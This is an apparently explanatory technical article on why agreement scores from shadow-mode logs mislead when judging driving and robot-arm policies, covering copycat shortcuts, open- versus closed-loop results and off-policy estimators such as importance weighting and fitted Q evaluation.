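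### Driving models that need no cameras

Copying should become less useful for predictions further ahead. If the correlation between steps of 0.1 seconds is 0.98 and again decays exponentially, it falls to about 0.55 after three seconds. Copying then has an error of 0.91, hardly better than guessing the average. Research on nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, showed that real driving can stay predictable for longer. Researchers commonly used the dataset to score driving models by the distance between a planned path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds.

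Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built a small network with no cameras or other sensors for the surroundings. Its input was 21 numbers describing the car's recent path, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn or go straight. They added the inputs one at a time:

| Input | Average distance from the human's path |
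|---|---|
| Past path | 0.97 m |
| Past path and acceleration | 0.49 m |
| Past path, acceleration and velocity | 0.35 m |
| All of these and the command | 0.29 m |

VAD-Base, a leading camera-based model, had an error of 0.37 m. The command also hinted at the human's future path, because it was set to "left" or "right" if the human moved more than two metres sideways in the next three seconds. Zhai and colleagues call their network an "impractical toy" and present its result as evidence against the evaluation method.

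Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected to using the past path because a human driver, not the model, had produced it. The same objection applies to an overwritten action history. But when they removed the past path, the network still had an error of only 0.35 m, because the velocity and acceleration it received also came from the human's driving. In 73.9% of the data, the car was driving straight.

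They also changed VAD-Base's inputs. With blank camera images it could no longer detect anything around the car, but its error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 m. Halving the speed it received raised the error to 3.19 m. A silent policy with no action history can have the same problem, because its speed readings also reflect the operator's actions.

Newer benchmarks make this shortcut less effective. NAVSIM leaves out scenes that a car could handle at constant velocity, and it scores planned paths for collisions, progress and comfort. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) reports a score of 20.7 for constant velocity, 66.4 for a network that receives only the car's motion and the navigation command, and about 94 for the best camera models.

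However, the car's motion can still reveal what the human was about to do. Löwens and colleagues replaced a model's camera input with stored information from earlier drives at the same place, which cannot show whether a traffic light is currently red. The model still scored 91.1, and it sometimes stopped at red lights. In most of the stops they examined at lights and crosswalks, the car's initial motion already showed braking, and the model continued it. The delivery robot's policy does the same when it "brakes" for the cyclist.

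### Why the leak varies between policies

The delivery robot's rule shows what determines the size of the leak. With w again as the weight on the last recorded speed, and b as the speed the policy would choose without it, the rule is c_t = w · a_{t−1} + (1 − w) · b. The error in the overwritten log is then

c_t − a_t = w · (a_{t−1} − a_t) + (1 − w) · (b − a_t).

The first term is the error of copying, and the second is the error of the policy's own choice, reduced by the factor 1 − w. With b = 0.80 m/s, the log would show:

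| Weight w | Error while the operator drives at 1.0 m/s | Error at the last step of braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 m/s | 0.80 m/s |
| 0.5 | 0.10 m/s | 0.45 m/s |
| 0.9 | 0.02 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| 1 (pure copying) | 0 | 0.10 m/s |

None of these policies would brake for the cyclist, but the ones that rely more on the history score higher throughout. A trained network has no single weight w, and how much it relies on the history can change from one situation to the next.

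How strongly a policy's actions depend on its previous action varies greatly with the type of policy. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trained robot-arm policies that received long histories of observations. It then measured how well each policy's actions could be predicted from the previous action, and compared the result with the same measure for the human demonstrators. Policies trained by regression, which learn to output a single best action, were more predictable than the humans, as in the earlier copycat research. Diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action step by step, depended too little on the previous action, 10 to 100 times less than the humans did.

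Depending too little on the past also hurts performance. Torne and colleagues trained diffusion policies to reconstruct their past actions as well as predict future ones. This brought the policies' dependence on the past close to the human level. In two simulated tasks that required memory, success rose from below 30% to nearly 100%. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* found less consistent benefits.

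In that retest, published in 2026, long-history policies trained to predict past actions did not always succeed. Part of the gain came instead from freezing the image-processing network after training it on short histories.

Torne and colleagues also use past actions while the robot is running. Their policy generates several candidate plans, each with a reconstruction of the past, and picks the plan whose reconstruction best matches the actions the robot executed. In shadow mode with overwriting, those would be the operator's actions, so the policy would favour plans that fit the operator's driving. This leak could raise the agreement score even if the network never receives an action history.

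The same information can become useful when a policy trains under its own control. *DriveMLP* (2026) compares driving planners with and without the car's own motion as an input, scored in simulation. Adding the input lowered the score of a transformer trained on human driving from 61 to 55, but raised the score of a planner trained by reinforcement learning in closed loop from 79 to 90. In closed-loop training, the past actions are the policy's own, so it is less likely to learn to treat them as a reliable guide to the right answer.

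The variety of the driving also affects the score. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark with more varied manoeuvres than nuScenes, Zhai and colleagues' camera-free network had the largest path error of the models tested. A policy that copies past actions faces a much easier test when the operator drives straight along an empty pavement all day than when the operator keeps stopping and turning.

### How to check a shadow log for copying

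The simplest check is to score a baseline that repeats the last executed action. In the example with ρ = 0.98, a policy with a mean squared error of 0.03 accounts for 97% of the variance in the operator's actions, but its error is only 25% lower than the baseline's. The delivery robot's policy has a larger error than the baseline both in steady driving (0.02 m/s against 0) and while braking (0.125 m/s against 0.10 m/s on average). When a policy does worse than the baseline, its agreement score is no evidence that it understands the scene. The policy may still be good, since it may have good reasons to drive differently from the operator.

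Beating this baseline is not enough either, because a rule that continues the latest change in speed, 2a_{t−1} − a_{t−2}, is wrong by 0.1 m/s at the first step of braking and exactly right at the other nine. A stronger baseline is a small network trained on the operator's past actions and the robot's measured motion but no camera images, similar to the one Zhai and colleagues built.

Evaluators can also score moments of change separately, because the overall average barely shows whether the policy stops for a cyclist. Suppose the operator brakes for ten steps on 20 occasions in an hour, or 200 of 36,000 steps. Leaving aside the stops and restarts, the policy's average error is 0.0206 m/s. If the policy braked perfectly, the average would be 0.0199 m/s.

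Li and colleagues found a real example of this when they trained a planner to detect map features as well. Its average path error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 m, but its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. Turns made up only about 13% of the evaluation data, so the planner that handled them worse had the lower average error.

The start of a change in the operator's action is the most informative part, because the policy's history does not yet contain it. When the operator first brakes, the delivery robot's policy still commands 0.98 m/s. One step later its command drops, but only because the operator's braking has entered its history. If a policy that does use its cameras reacts just 0.1 seconds later than the operator, the log can't show whether it detected the cyclist or copied the operator.

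To test whether a policy detects the cyclist or copies the braking, an evaluator can rerun it on the recorded sensor data while holding the action history at its values from before the braking. A policy that detects the cyclist should still slow down, while the delivery robot's policy stays at 0.98 m/s. The evaluator would also have to hold the measured speed, or the policy could copy the braking from that. The policy can also infer the robot's motion from the camera images, so the test works best over a few steps, before the images differ much from the held values.

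Lee's swap test is a more general version. The evaluator replaces one input with its value from another moment and measures how much the command changes. Replacing the delivery robot's recorded speed of 1.0 m/s with 0.5 m/s lowers its command from 0.98 to 0.53 m/s. The command drops by 90% as much as the recorded speed, which recovers the weight w = 0.9. Swapping is usually better than filling the history with zeros, because zeros may be unfamiliar to the policy or may mean "standing still". A swapped value can still contradict the other inputs, and a policy might react to the contradiction.

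A swap test on a shadow log measures which inputs the policy relies on in the operator's situations, but the policy may rely on different inputs elsewhere. After further training on situations that the drone itself had reached, Lee's policy still made almost no use of the camera image on expert flights, where swapping the image changed the command by 0.02 m/s. In situations from the policy's own flights, the median change was 0.17 m/s, and in a tenth of cases it was at least 1.41 m/s.

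A policy may need its past actions to handle motor delay or remember what it has already done, so relying on them isn't always a fault. When Lee withheld both the last command and the measured velocity, the policy stopped copying, but it fitted the expert's flights much less well and completed no more missions than the best policy that copied. Removing the action history also doesn't guarantee that a policy will rely on relevant information. *BPP* (2026) notes that policies with long observation histories can also rely on irrelevant patterns over time.

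## How well agreement predicts performance under the policy's own control

An agreement score misses compounding errors and rewards copying, but it would still be useful if policies that agree more with the real controller also tended to perform better. Researchers have tested this by scoring the same policies on recorded data and again while they controlled a car or a robot arm. None used a live shadow run, but a recording is a close substitute.

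### Driving models

In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues tested policies in two simple towns of the CARLA simulator and found only a limited correlation between steering error on recorded data and how often a policy completed its route. They proposed offline metrics that correlated better with route completion. One, quantized classification error (QCE), sorts steering into left, straight and right and counts wrong classes. Another, thresholded relative error (TRE), counts an error only if it exceeds a tenth of the expert's steering angle.

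*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison in more complex traffic. The researchers tested 82 variants of TransFuser, a driving model that plans a path from camera images and, in some variants, laser scans. The variants also differed in image network, length of training and the share of the network that the researchers switched off at random to widen the range of driving quality. Each variant drove 36 simulated routes averaging 1.5 km. Its Driving Score is the share of each route it completed, multiplied by a penalty for collisions and traffic offences and averaged over the routes.

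The older metrics did poorly on this test. Aich and colleagues got a better result by giving more weight to moments when the policy was uncertain. They ran each policy several times on the same input, switched off a different random part of the network each time, and took the variance u of the outputs. The uncertainty-weighted error is

UWE = Σ_j m_j · E[ u^γ · ℓ_j ],

where the ℓ_j are ordinary measures such as absolute and squared error, the m_j are optimised weights, and γ sets how strongly uncertainty counts.

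| Offline metric | Correlation with Driving Score | Pairs of policies in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| QCE | 0.22 | 57% |
| TRE | 0.56 | 69% |
| Uncertainty-weighted error | 0.69 | 74% |
| The same, with uncertainty from several separate networks | 0.80 | 80% |

The last column is calculated from the correlation, not reported in the study. If two scores are jointly normal with correlation r, they rank a random pair of policies in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, compared with 50% for guessing.

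The weighting probably helps because most driving is uneventful. In the delivery robot's hour, with 200 braking steps out of 36,000, braking gets 0.6% of the weight in an ordinary average. It gets 22% in the weighted average if the variance is 50 times as high during braking and γ is 1. Using a single network's weights for all 82 models worked about as well, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.73 depending on how long that network had trained. The improvement therefore seems to come more from picking out difficult moments than from measuring each policy's own uncertainty.

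The improvement is also fairly small, from a correlation of 0.61 for the best earlier metric to 0.69. The standard error would be about 0.06 if the 82 models were independent, but many were checkpoints of the same network, so it is probably larger. The paper doesn't say which models were used to optimise the weights, and if they were the same 82, the correlation is somewhat inflated. The models also varied widely in driving quality, which makes them easier to rank than two good candidates a developer might be choosing between.

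Results on real vehicles were similar but less clear-cut. When a small wheeled robot drove short courses with traffic lights and mechanical toys crossing its path, the uncertainty-weighted action error correlated best with every closed-loop measure. When a modified radio-controlled car drove longer routes across a pedestrian plaza, the weighted error best predicted whether the car finished, but the unweighted action error better predicted the Driving Score.

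### Why the correlation falls in longer runs

Several researchers had already shown that a high open-loop score can mean little when Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes in *BridgeSim*. They cite the camera-free network of Zhai and colleagues and a 2023 paper by Dauner and colleagues, whose rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, won a competition on the nuPlan driving benchmark. In *BridgeSim*'s open-loop mode, the simulated car follows the human's recorded actions while the policy proposes a new path at every step, so the physical loop is open, just as in shadow mode. Zhao and colleagues score the paths by rules about collisions, road edges, traffic lights and comfort, not by similarity to the human's path.

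The policies plan four seconds ahead, and the open-loop score was still a useful predictor when the closed-loop runs also lasted four seconds. The correlation fell sharply when Zhao and colleagues extended the runs to 8, 12 and 16 seconds. They computed it over only about five policies, so its exact size is uncertain, but compounding errors would produce this kind of fall. A better offline metric would not prevent the fall, since this one already measured the quality of each path directly.

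DiffusionDriveV2 is a version of DiffusionDrive with additional reinforcement learning, using rewards computed in open loop. It has a higher open-loop score than the original, but its closed-loop score was 29.8, compared with 43.3 for the original. The additional training apparently raised the open-loop score but made the policy worse at driving. On the same scenarios, the human's recorded driving scored 91.1, and the best unmodified model, comma.ai's openpilot, scored 64.8.

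Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to two causes. The smaller one is that the simulator's images look different from the real photographs on which many of the policies were trained. A learned correction of the image features recovered much of that loss. A live shadow run avoids this problem because the policy receives real sensor data. The larger cause is that training rewards a complete four-second plan, as if the car would follow all of it. In closed loop, the car follows only the beginning of each plan before the policy makes another, and other traffic may react in the meantime.

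Their remedy, test-time adaptation, improves the policies without retraining them. Besides correcting the image features, it rescores the policy's candidate plans over the four seconds they cover. It also keeps the rest of the old plan unless a new one scores higher, which stops the car from switching back and forth between plans. With simulated traffic that reacted to the car, all three policies improved:

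| Policy | Closed-loop score | With test-time adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 45.3 | 62.7 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 31.9 | 54.0 |
| RAP | 60.0 | 79.1 |

Some of this gain comes from extra information, because the added scorer uses almost the same rules as the final evaluation and assumes access to a map and the speeds of surrounding vehicles. Still, the same trained network can perform very differently depending on the software that selects and executes its plans. A shadow log would not show part of that difference, because the rule for keeping old plans rarely has its usual effect once the operator has departed from those plans.

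### Planners that score alike until something disturbs them

A policy's ability to recover from small errors can vary a lot even among policies with nearly the same score. Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Shift & Drift*, tested this by adding noise to five planners' acceleration and steering commands before the simulated car carried them out. One kind of noise is independent at every step. The other follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random disturbance that lasts for a while and gradually returns to zero:

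dx = −2x dt + σ dW,

where x is the disturbance, dW is fresh random noise and σ is its strength. The disturbance typically lasts about half a second, as a gust of wind might. These are the scores on nuPlan with the strongest noise and with other traffic following recordings:

| Planner | No noise | Independent noise | Lasting noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
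| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 |

The top three planners were about one point apart without noise and up to 24 points apart with lasting noise. CaRL trained with closed-loop reinforcement learning, so it had practised recovering from its own mistakes. PLUTO, Diffusion Planner and PlanTF learned mainly from human driving and lost the most points, although their training had included recovery from disturbed positions. CaRL's reward also resembled the benchmark's score, and Canevaro and colleagues say it is still unclear how much each difference contributed.

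Lasting noise did more damage even though it was smaller. Its standard deviation settles at σ/√(2 × 2), or half of σ, compared with σ for the independent noise. Independent pushes partly cancel out, but a lasting push keeps moving the car in one direction. A policy's own bias, such as the delivery robot's tendency toward 0.80 m/s, also pushes in one direction.

The benchmark includes no offline scores, so it doesn't show how well agreement predicts these results. But in an overwritten shadow log, the operator corrects every disturbance, so a planner like CaRL and one like PLUTO could look equally good.

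### Robot arms

The evidence from robot manipulation is mixed. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations to pick up a green ball with a low-cost arm and drop it in a basket. He measured the average action error of 82 trained networks on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared it with the results of 930 runs on the real arm.

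Within each kind of policy, lower error tended to go with more success, with rank correlations between −0.23 and −0.88, where −1 would be ideal. But the number of training demonstrations predicted success just as well. Among networks trained on the same demonstrations, which developers often need to choose between, the error did not predict success.

Between different kinds of policy, the ranking was nearly reversed, with higher error going with more success. At 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success was +0.90, and the policy with the lowest error, a diffusion policy, succeeded in 3 of its 110 runs across all training sizes. There are two reasons to be cautious about the +0.90. It rests on five groups of networks, and a random ordering of five would give a correlation at least that high about 4% of the time. Cowling also scored each policy over the number of steps it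 executes before replanning, which ranges from 24 to 100, and longer plans naturally have larger errors.

The most common failure explains much of the reversal. In 96% of the runs with that diffusion policy, the arm never left its resting position. The same happened in 47% of runs with SmolVLA, a small model that takes images and language as input, and in none with the larger π0.5. Held-out demonstrations can't contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. SmolVLA and π0.5 both execute 50 steps at a time, which makes them the fairest comparison:

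| With 200 demonstrations | SmolVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out demonstrations | 4.98 | 5.11 |
| Success, if the arm started | 71% | 73% |
| Success in all runs | 38% | 73% |

The two are about equally good once they are moving, and the error reflects this. Among SmolVLA runs in which the arm started, the correlation between error and success was −0.81. In a shadow run, the operator starts every movement, so the same failure to start would not show up in the log. With overwriting, a policy that never starts could even appear to start slightly late, as the delivery robot's policy appears to brake.

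Diffusion policies trained on demonstrations without the idle seconds at the start succeeded in 34 of 70 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for policies trained with those seconds included. The policies trained without them had slightly higher error on held-out data, though the two held-out sets contained different frames.

Part of the problem is averaging over moments that don't matter. A gripper carrying a bottle across a table can lift it higher than the demonstrator did without harm, but it has to be precise when it grasps the bottle's neck. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore had an AI model pick out the critical parts of each demonstration from video and computed the mean squared error (MSE) only there. They also allowed small differences in timing. Across 27 policies in a simulator with 49 tasks, the rank correlation with success strengthened from −0.61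 to −0.87. Diffusion policies on a real arm gave consistent results in four tasks.

For five policies that differed only in the amount of training data, the ordinary error correlated at +0.90 with success, so policies with higher error again tended to succeed more often. The policy with the lowest error succeeded 9 percentage points less often than the best of the five. The critical-interval error correlated at −0.70 with success and was lowest for the best policy. In Cowling's experiment, more data lowered the error and raised success, so even the direction of the relationship can vary between settings.

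### When recorded states were enough

Estimating a controller setting is a case where a recording worked almost as well as the policy's own runs. A robot arm's low-level controller has gains for stiffness and damping. Yang and colleagues choose these gains by comparing a policy's proposed actions with those of the demonstrators. They fit a simple physical model to the demonstrations, run the unchanged policy on the recorded frames, and calculate how much effort and energy its actions would involve. The scale factor is

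s = min(1, 1/U_effort, 1/√U_energy),

where each U is the policy's value divided by a limit taken from the demonstrations. A policy that pushes twice as hard as the limit gets a scale of at most 0.5. The stiffness is then multiplied by s², which gives the spring in the controller the same energy as shrinking the policy's actions by s.

To check whether demonstration frames were good enough, Yang and colleagues also let the policies control a simulated arm and calculated the stiffness factor from those runs:

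| Group of tasks | Factor from recorded frames | Factor from the policy's own runs | Success with each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.699 | 0.646 | 89.0% and 89.7% |
| Object | 0.461 | 0.460 | 86.4% and 86.3% |
| Spatial | 0.531 | 0.546 | 88.3% and 88.1% |

The paper describes the factors as within 0.05 of each other, though the difference for the first group is slightly larger, at 0.053. Overall success was 87.9% with one set and 88.0% with the other, compared with 78.5% at the default gains.

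A single gain is easier to estimate off-policy than task success. Yang and colleagues' calculation covers short sequences of actions that each start from a recorded state, so errors have little time to build up. It also condenses many sequences into one typical value, which changes little if the policy behaves differently in a few unfamiliar situations, even though task success can depend entirely on them.

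Suppose that when the delivery robot's policy drives, 5% of its steps are in situations missing from the operator's log. In those situations, its commands are 20% larger than usual, and 2% of them cause a mistake it can't undo. Its average command is only 1% larger than in the log, but it makes such a mistake once every 1,000 steps on average, so only 37% of 1,000-step runs avoid one. If the policy makes no such mistakes in the operator's situations, an estimate based on the log would be 100%.

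A rough estimate of the gain was also good enough, since a difference of 0.053 in the stiffness factor changed success by less than one percentage point. The policies succeeded in most of their runs before any retuning, so the situations they reached were probably not far from the demonstrations. Recorded frames might work less well for a policy that usually fails. Yang and colleagues also used frames alone to set gains for a real arm, and success rose in all four tasks, but they didn't calculate gains from the policies' own runs on that arm.

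### Disagreement is not always error

All the agreement scores are calculated as if the human or expert were correct. If the pavement has a speed limit of 0.80 m/s, the delivery robot's policy is right and the operator is breaking the limit by driving at 1.0 m/s. The overwritten log still shows an error of 0.02 m/s for the policy.

With a* as the best possible action, c as the policy's command and a as the executed action, the average squared disagreement is

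E[(c − a)²] = E[(c − a*)²] + E[(a − a*)²] − 2 · E[(c − a*)(a − a*)].

The policy's own error is only the first term. The next is the operator's error, and the last is large when both make the same mistakes. Suppose the operator's speed varies around the ideal with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s:

| Policy | Typical error | Typical disagreement with the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the ideal speed | 0 | 0.05 m/s |
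| Repeats half of each deviation | 0.025 m/s | 0.025 m/s |
| Repeats every deviation | 0.05 m/s | 0 |

The ranking by disagreement is exactly the reverse of the ranking by error. Overwriting makes this reversal more likely if the operator's deviations last for several steps, because they are then already in the history, and the delivery robot's rule repeats 90% of the latest one. A policy that receives no action history or measured speed would have to make the same mistakes independently.

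A recorded action may also be right only in the situation where the human chose it. Canevaro and colleagues replayed human driving on nuPlan while simulated traffic reacted to the car. The replay scored 82.0, lower than four of the five planners, because a recording can't respond when another car does something new.

Scoring actions by their consequences avoids treating the human as perfect, but the scoring rules can also be wrong. On new recordings from German cities and San Francisco, human drivers scored only about 65 under nuPlan's usual rules, mostly because the rules counted safe manoeuvres among pedestrians as violations. Canevaro and colleagues loosened several limits, which raised the score to about 90. It would be worth having people judge a sample of the large disagreements in a shadow log without knowing which action came from the policy.

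### Isolating the effect of the action history

None of these studies varied whose actions went into a policy's history. The models that Aich and colleagues tested receive the car's speed but no past actions, and Cowling describes his policies as acting on current camera images and joint positions. The weak correlations and reversed rankings therefore apply to recorded data in general, including a shadow log, whether or not an evaluator overwrites the policy's action history. The research on copycat policies does concern past actions, but it mostly compares policies that receive them with policies that don't, and rarely compares whose actions they receive.

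Huang and colleagues come closest to keeping a policy's own past in an offline score. Some robots average the actions that several overlapping plans propose for the same moment, and the critical-interval error can include this step:

f̄(o_t)_i = (1/H) · Σ_{h=0}^{H−1} f(o_{t−h})_{i+h}.

Here f(o_t)_i is the action for step i of the plan made at time t, and H is the number of plans averaged, which was eight in the experiments. The policy makes every plan in the average, using observations from the demonstrator. It doesn't receive the average as input, so the action-history loop stays open.

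An experiment on overwriting would need a simulator and policies that take an action history as input. Researchers would run each policy twice on the same recorded observations, once with the executed actions in its history and once with its own commands, and then measure its closed-loop performance in the simulator. Only the history would differ between the two offline runs, so it would account for any difference in how well the two agreement scores predict performance. With around 80 policies, the standard error of each correlation would be near 0.06, small enough to detect a large effect but not a small one.

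However, the policy may react to the mismatch between its own commands and the recorded motion. Researchers could limit this by resetting the history to the executed actions every n steps and scoring the last command before each reset. For the delivery robot, the error would be 0.02 m/s with n = 1, 0.08 with n = 5 and 0.13 with n = 10, compared with 0.20 m/s in deployment. If the error predicted deployment performance better with n = 5 or 10 than with n = 1, overwriting would be hiding useful information. If it predicted performance equally well, most of the gap would probably come from the physical loop, which no choice of history can close.

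## Estimating closed-loop performance from a shadow log

A shadow log records the operator's driving, but an evaluator can still use it to estimate how the shadow policy would drive. Statistical methods reweight the recorded data. Simulation methods start from a recorded scene and let the policy drive from there. Both are meant to estimate the errors that build up only when a policy's own actions affect the situations it faces next.

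### Importance weighting

Some of the operator's runs look like runs the policy could have produced. Importance weighting counts those runs more and the others less. The weight of a run with T steps is

W = Π_{t=1}^{T} π(a_t | h_t) / β(a_t | h_t),

where π(a_t | h_t) and β(a_t | h_t) are the probabilities that the silent policy and the real controller gave to the executed action. The average of W times the run's total cost, over all logged runs, is an estimate of the policy's own cost.

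In the obstacle example, braking carries a penalty of 1 point, driving on carries a penalty of 10, and the operator brakes 95% of the time. If the policy would brake 80% of the time, runs with braking get a weight of 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, and the others get 0.20/0.05, or 4. The weighted average penalty is 0.95 × 0.84 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 × 10 = 2.8, which is what the policy would incur on average. The unweighted average is 1.45.

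The probability of a longer run also depends on how the world responds to each action. The probabilities of these responses are the same whoever chose the action, so they cancel in the ratio and the evaluator doesn't need a model of the world.

The product in the numerator must be the probability that the policy would have chosen the whole recorded sequence. If the policy had chosen that sequence, its history would contain the recorded actions, so the overwritten history is the right input. If the history contains the policy's own commands instead, the product isn't the probability of any run the policy could produce in deployment.

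The difference is large even for the delivery robot. Suppose again that the policy's predictions have a spread of 0.1 m/s. With 1.0 m/s in its history, the policy predicts 0.98 m/s, and the probability density at the operator's 1.0 m/s is 98% of the density at the predicted speed. After five seconds of plain shadow mode, it predicts 0.80 m/s and the ratio falls to 14%. Multiplied over ten steps, these ratios become 82% and about two billionths. The weights from plain shadow mode would be wrong because they would correct the log towards a machine that carries out one action and records a different one in its history. They would still average 1, so the common check of their average would not reveal the fault.

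Like action surprise, the weights require the policy's predicted distribution at every step, so the software has to save it with each command.

### Why the weights fail on long runs

Suppose both controllers' actions follow normal distributions with the same spread, and their averages differ by δ standard deviations. If z is the operator's deviation from the operator's own average, in standard deviations towards the policy's average, the weight for one step is

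w = exp(δz − δ²/2).

For a standard normal z, the average of e^{kz} is e^{k²/2}. Therefore

E[w] = e^{−δ²/2} · e^{δ²/2} = 1,

E[w²] = e^{−δ²} · e^{(2δ)²/2} = e^{δ²}.

If δ is the same at every step, whatever the history, the factors multiply and E[W²] = e^{Tδ²}. The usual measure of how many ordinary samples n weighted runs are worth is

n_eff = (Σ W)² / Σ W² ≈ n / E[W²] = n · e^{−Tδ²}.

With δ = 0.3 and T = 100, the exponent is 100 × 0.09 = 9, so the evaluator needs roughly e⁹ ≈ 8,100 logs for one effective sample.

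| Difference between averages, δ | 10 steps | 100 steps | 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 logs | 2.7 logs | 400 logs |
| 0.2 | 1.5 logs | 55 logs | 26 billion logs |
| 0.3 | 2.5 logs | 8,100 logs | 3 × 10²³ logs |

In the case with 8,100 logs per effective sample, about one run in 740 carries half of the total weight. A set of 500 logs has an even chance of containing none of those runs, and the estimate may then look stable while being badly wrong.

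If the operator's speeds have the same spread as the policy's, the delivery robot has δ = 0.2, because the average speeds differ by 0.02 m/s and the spread is 0.1 m/s. Action surprise provides δ²/2 nats of evidence per step, so the same disagreement that could reveal the overwrite also ruins the weights. By the time the policy has 10 nats of evidence that somebody else chose the actions, it takes e²⁰ logs, or almost 500 million, to get one effective sample.

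Short windows are much easier to evaluate. An evaluator can cut an hour of driving into 3,600 one-second windows and weight each using only its own ten steps. If the windows are independent and each effective sample takes 1.5 of them, they are equivalent to about 2,400 windows of the policy's own driving. The weighted average speed at the end of a window would be close to 0.87 m/s, the speed the policy reaches after one second in control, even though the robot averaged 1.0 m/s over the log. The weighting restores both feedback loops for one second, but every window still starts in a situation that the operator reached.

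### Human operators and deterministic policies

Nobody knows the exact probability with which a human operator picks each speed, so the evaluator has to estimate these probabilities, β, from the log. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) shows that basing the estimate on a longer history, as well as the current situation, lowers the variance of the corrected result in large samples but increases its bias in small ones.

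Small errors in β also compound over steps. If the operator and the policy behave identically but the evaluator overestimates the spread of the operator's actions by 10%, the average weight is 1.015 per step instead of 1. After 100 steps, the average cumulative weight is 4.6. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes this common factor, but individual runs still count too much or too little.

A harder problem arises when the operator reacts to something the log doesn't contain. Suppose a driver brakes on hearing a siren that no sensor records, and otherwise drives on. Driving on then always looks safe in the log, because the driver did it only when there was no siren, and no estimate of β from the recorded data can correct this. Importance weighting is therefore better suited to logs from a remote operator who receives only the robot's own sensor data than to logs from a driver in the car.

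Deterministic policies cause a different failure. The delivery robot's original rule always commands 0.98 m/s after 1.0 m/s, so it has zero probability of choosing exactly 1.0 and every run has a weight of zero. An evaluator can treat the policy as if it added random noise, but the estimate is then for a noisier policy. Reducing the noise brings that policy closer to the real one but leaves less overlap between the two controllers. If both had a spread of only 0.02 m/s, δ would be 1, and even one second would require 22,000 logs per effective sample.

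When there are only a few discrete actions, a deterministic policy can choose exactly the action the operator took. If it has a 95% chance of doing so at each step, independently of the other steps, it will match the operator throughout in about 0.6% of 100-step runs, and the evaluator would have to discard the rest.

### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation uses single steps instead of complete runs, so it needs no long product of probabilities. It estimates Q(h, a), the expected total reward if the robot does a in situation h and the silent policy drives from then on:

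1. Start with a network Q that outputs 0 for every input.
2. For each logged step, compute the target y_t = r_t + γ · Q(h_{t+1}, c_{t+1}). Here r_t is the recorded reward, γ is the discount factor, and c_{t+1} is the silent policy's command in the next situation. If the policy samples its commands, average Q over them.
3. Train Q to output y_t for the situation h_t and the executed action a_t.
4. Repeat the calculation of targets and the training until Q stops changing.
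5. Average Q(h_1, c_1) over the starts of the logged runs.

An overwritten log already contains the right commands for the target, because c_{t+1} is what the policy proposed after a history h_{t+1} that includes the executed action a_t. In plain shadow mode, the policy would compute c_{t+1} from a history containing an action that was never executed. Using the operator's next action in the target would also be wrong, because Q would then estimate the operator's performance rather than the policy's.

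In a simple example, a delivery robot makes at most two decisions per run. It either holds its line or drifts towards the kerb, and after a drift it either steers back or rolls off. The reward is 1 if it stays on the pavement and 0 if it rolls off. A careless operator drifts in 10% of runs and fails to steer back in 10% of those. The policy would drift in half of its runs and fail to steer back in half of those, so its true average reward is 0.75.

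Fitted Q evaluation estimates this correctly. In the logged runs with a drift, the reward is 1 for steering back and 0 for rolling off, so a drift has a value of 0.5 under the policy. Holding the line has a value of 1, and the average of the two is 0.75. The method combines pieces of different runs and needs neither the operator's probabilities nor a random policy.

However, it needs examples of rolling off, which happens in one run in 100. If a better operator always steered back, the network would have to extrapolate the value of not steering back. Every logged run would have earned 1, so the network might well estimate that value as 1 and give the policy a perfect score.

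*Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* (Zhang and Jiang, 2025) describes the standard requirement that the policy must not reach any combination of state and action vastly more often than the operator did. This is enough if the current state contains everything relevant to the future. If the complete history is needed, the requirement applies to whole sequences of observations and actions, and the ratio of the policy's frequency to the operator's grows exponentially with sequence length, as the importance weights do. The delivery robot's simple rule avoids this problem because it depends only on the last recorded speed.

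### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation starts with the value from fitted Q evaluation and uses importance weights to correct its errors. For one logged run, the estimate is

V(h_1) + Σ_t γ^{t−1} · W_t · [ r_t + γ · V(h_{t+1}) − Q(h_t, a_t) ].

V(h) is the average of Q over the policy's possible actions in situation h, and W_t is the product of the weights up to step t. The bracket is the difference between what happened at that step and what Q predicted. If Q is exact, the brackets average to zero, so errors in the weights do not bias the estimate. The corrections also cancel the errors in Q on average when the weights are exact.

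Suppose Q wrongly assigns a value of 1 to everything in the kerb example:

| What the operator did | Share of runs | Reward | Weight | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held the line | 90% | 1 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Drifted and steered back | 9% | 1 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Drifted and rolled off | 1% | 0 | 25 | −24 |

The average of the last column is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 24 = 0.75, so the correction works. But the whole correction comes from the one run in 100 that contains a drift off the pavement. With 20 logged runs, there is an 82% chance that none contains such a drift, in which case the estimate stays at 1.

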